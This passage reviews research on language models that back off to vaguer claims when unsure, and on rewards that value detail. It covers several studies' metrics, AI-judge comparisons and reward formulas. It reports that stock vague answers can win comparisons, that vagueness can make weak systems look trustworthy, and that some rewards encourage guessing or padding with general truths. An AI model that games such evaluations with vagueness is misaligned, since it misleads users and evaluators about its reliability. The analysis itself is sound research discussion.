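Goren and colleagues checked their measure of information by having an AI agent with web access research 500 pairs of counts. The scores from Wikidata were within 0.05 of the researched scores in only about half of cases, although the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75. That correlation supports the overall ranking of claims more than the exact size of the advantage over deletion. Goren and colleagues also measure errors as a share of all claims, so adding general truths can lower the error rate even if every false claim remains.

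A score that only ranks answers can favour uninformative ones. Ellinger and Groh compared answers to new kinds of questions by preferring a correct answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one. If both answers were correct, they preferred the more specific. The trained models improved on these questions. Asked who wrote the *Henriade*, a poem by Voltaire, the smallest model answered "Jean Racine" before training and "a French author" afterwards. But stock answers such as "it was written by an author" still won more often than they lost against every model. Against the trained Qwen model, which did best, the stock answer won 48% of comparisons and lost 33%. A stock answer wins outright whenever the model is wrong, however little the stock answer tells the reader.

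Goren and colleagues also tested usefulness by asking AI judges to compare 100 edited answers with the originals. The judges preferred the edited version in 58 cases and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 cases and the edited version in only 3. The two versions were often about equally correct, and the original had more detail. People also often prefer a specific estimate, even one that narrowly misses the true value.

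Huang and colleagues warn that developers could misuse backing off to make "weak systems appear trustworthy through vagueness alone". In Goren and colleagues' study, for example, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims had no support. At a threshold of 98, that fell to 17%, but the text kept only 18% of the information and ended, "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." A reader who saw only the vaguer version would not know how unreliable the original was. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy together with how much detail remains and how much of that detail has support.

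### Whether the models know when to back off

These methods work only if a model's confidence is lower for its errors. Goren and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b gave a random correct claim higher confidence than a random incorrect one 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the probabilities the model assigned to the words of each claim gave a slightly lower figure, 69%. Backing off beat deletion by about the same margin with either measure of confidence, but error rates were higher with the word probabilities.

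Asking the model whether each claim was true or false, and taking the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence, scored only 35%. Gong and colleagues used this kind of question to decide which facts to delete. Their model was different, so their figure may be better, but unreliable confidence could help explain why their model so often missed its targets.

A model's stated confidence is also not a reliable probability. In a test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b used a threshold of 80, but the fact-checker found no support for 64% of the claims in the final texts. Some of these may be true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Developers can correct for overconfidence by using questions with known answers to choose the threshold. When Goren and colleagues did this with 30% of their prompts, the average error rate on the rest was close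 to the target.

Ellinger and Groh's models gave broader answers more often when the original model had been less confident. The odds of doing so were between 1.3 and 11 times as high for low-confidence answers as for high-confidence ones, depending on the model and the questions. But consistent errors remained. For example, all 20 of Gemma's samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898 instead of 1893. Training changed its answer from "January 29, 1898" to "1898", which removed the wrong day but didn't correct the year.

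### Rewarding detail during training

Developers can also train a model directly with a reward that depends on how specific its answers are. Many rewards give no credit for a correct but less specific answer. For short questions, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for an exact match, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by guessing whenever it is more than 10% confident. If the expected answer is "1859", "in the 1850s" scores 0, which is less than "I don't know" scores.

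For long answers, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares a reward that includes detail with an all-or-nothing reward that penalizes any contradiction with the evidence. Under the all-or-nothing reward, extra claims can only add risk. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims 36%. The training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which limits how short its answers become.

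The reward that includes detail comes from Chen and colleagues. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are correct, it earns

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F),

plus a bonus if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer. The first term rewards accuracy, and λ sets the weight on detail. Suppose an answer already has nine claims, all correct. With λ = 0, adding a tenth raises the expected reward only if its credence is above 0.90. With λ = 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.81, and with λ = 1 it falls to 0.44. Too high a weight would therefore encourage the model to add claims that are probably false.

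Across six tests in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points and the level of detail rose by 23%. So rewarding detail doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though another choice of λ could give a different result. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead penalizes long answers and uses separate rewards for factual accuracy and general quality.

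Chen and colleagues' detail term counts correct claims regardless of how specific they are. "Darwin's book came out in the nineteenth century" scores the same as "Darwin's book came out in 1859". A model could therefore replace every uncertain detail with a safer, more general claim without lowering its score on this term, although the judge might prefer a more specific answer. Weighting each correct claim by how informative it is would remove that incentive, but the developer would need a more reliable measure of informativeness than the Wikidata counts.
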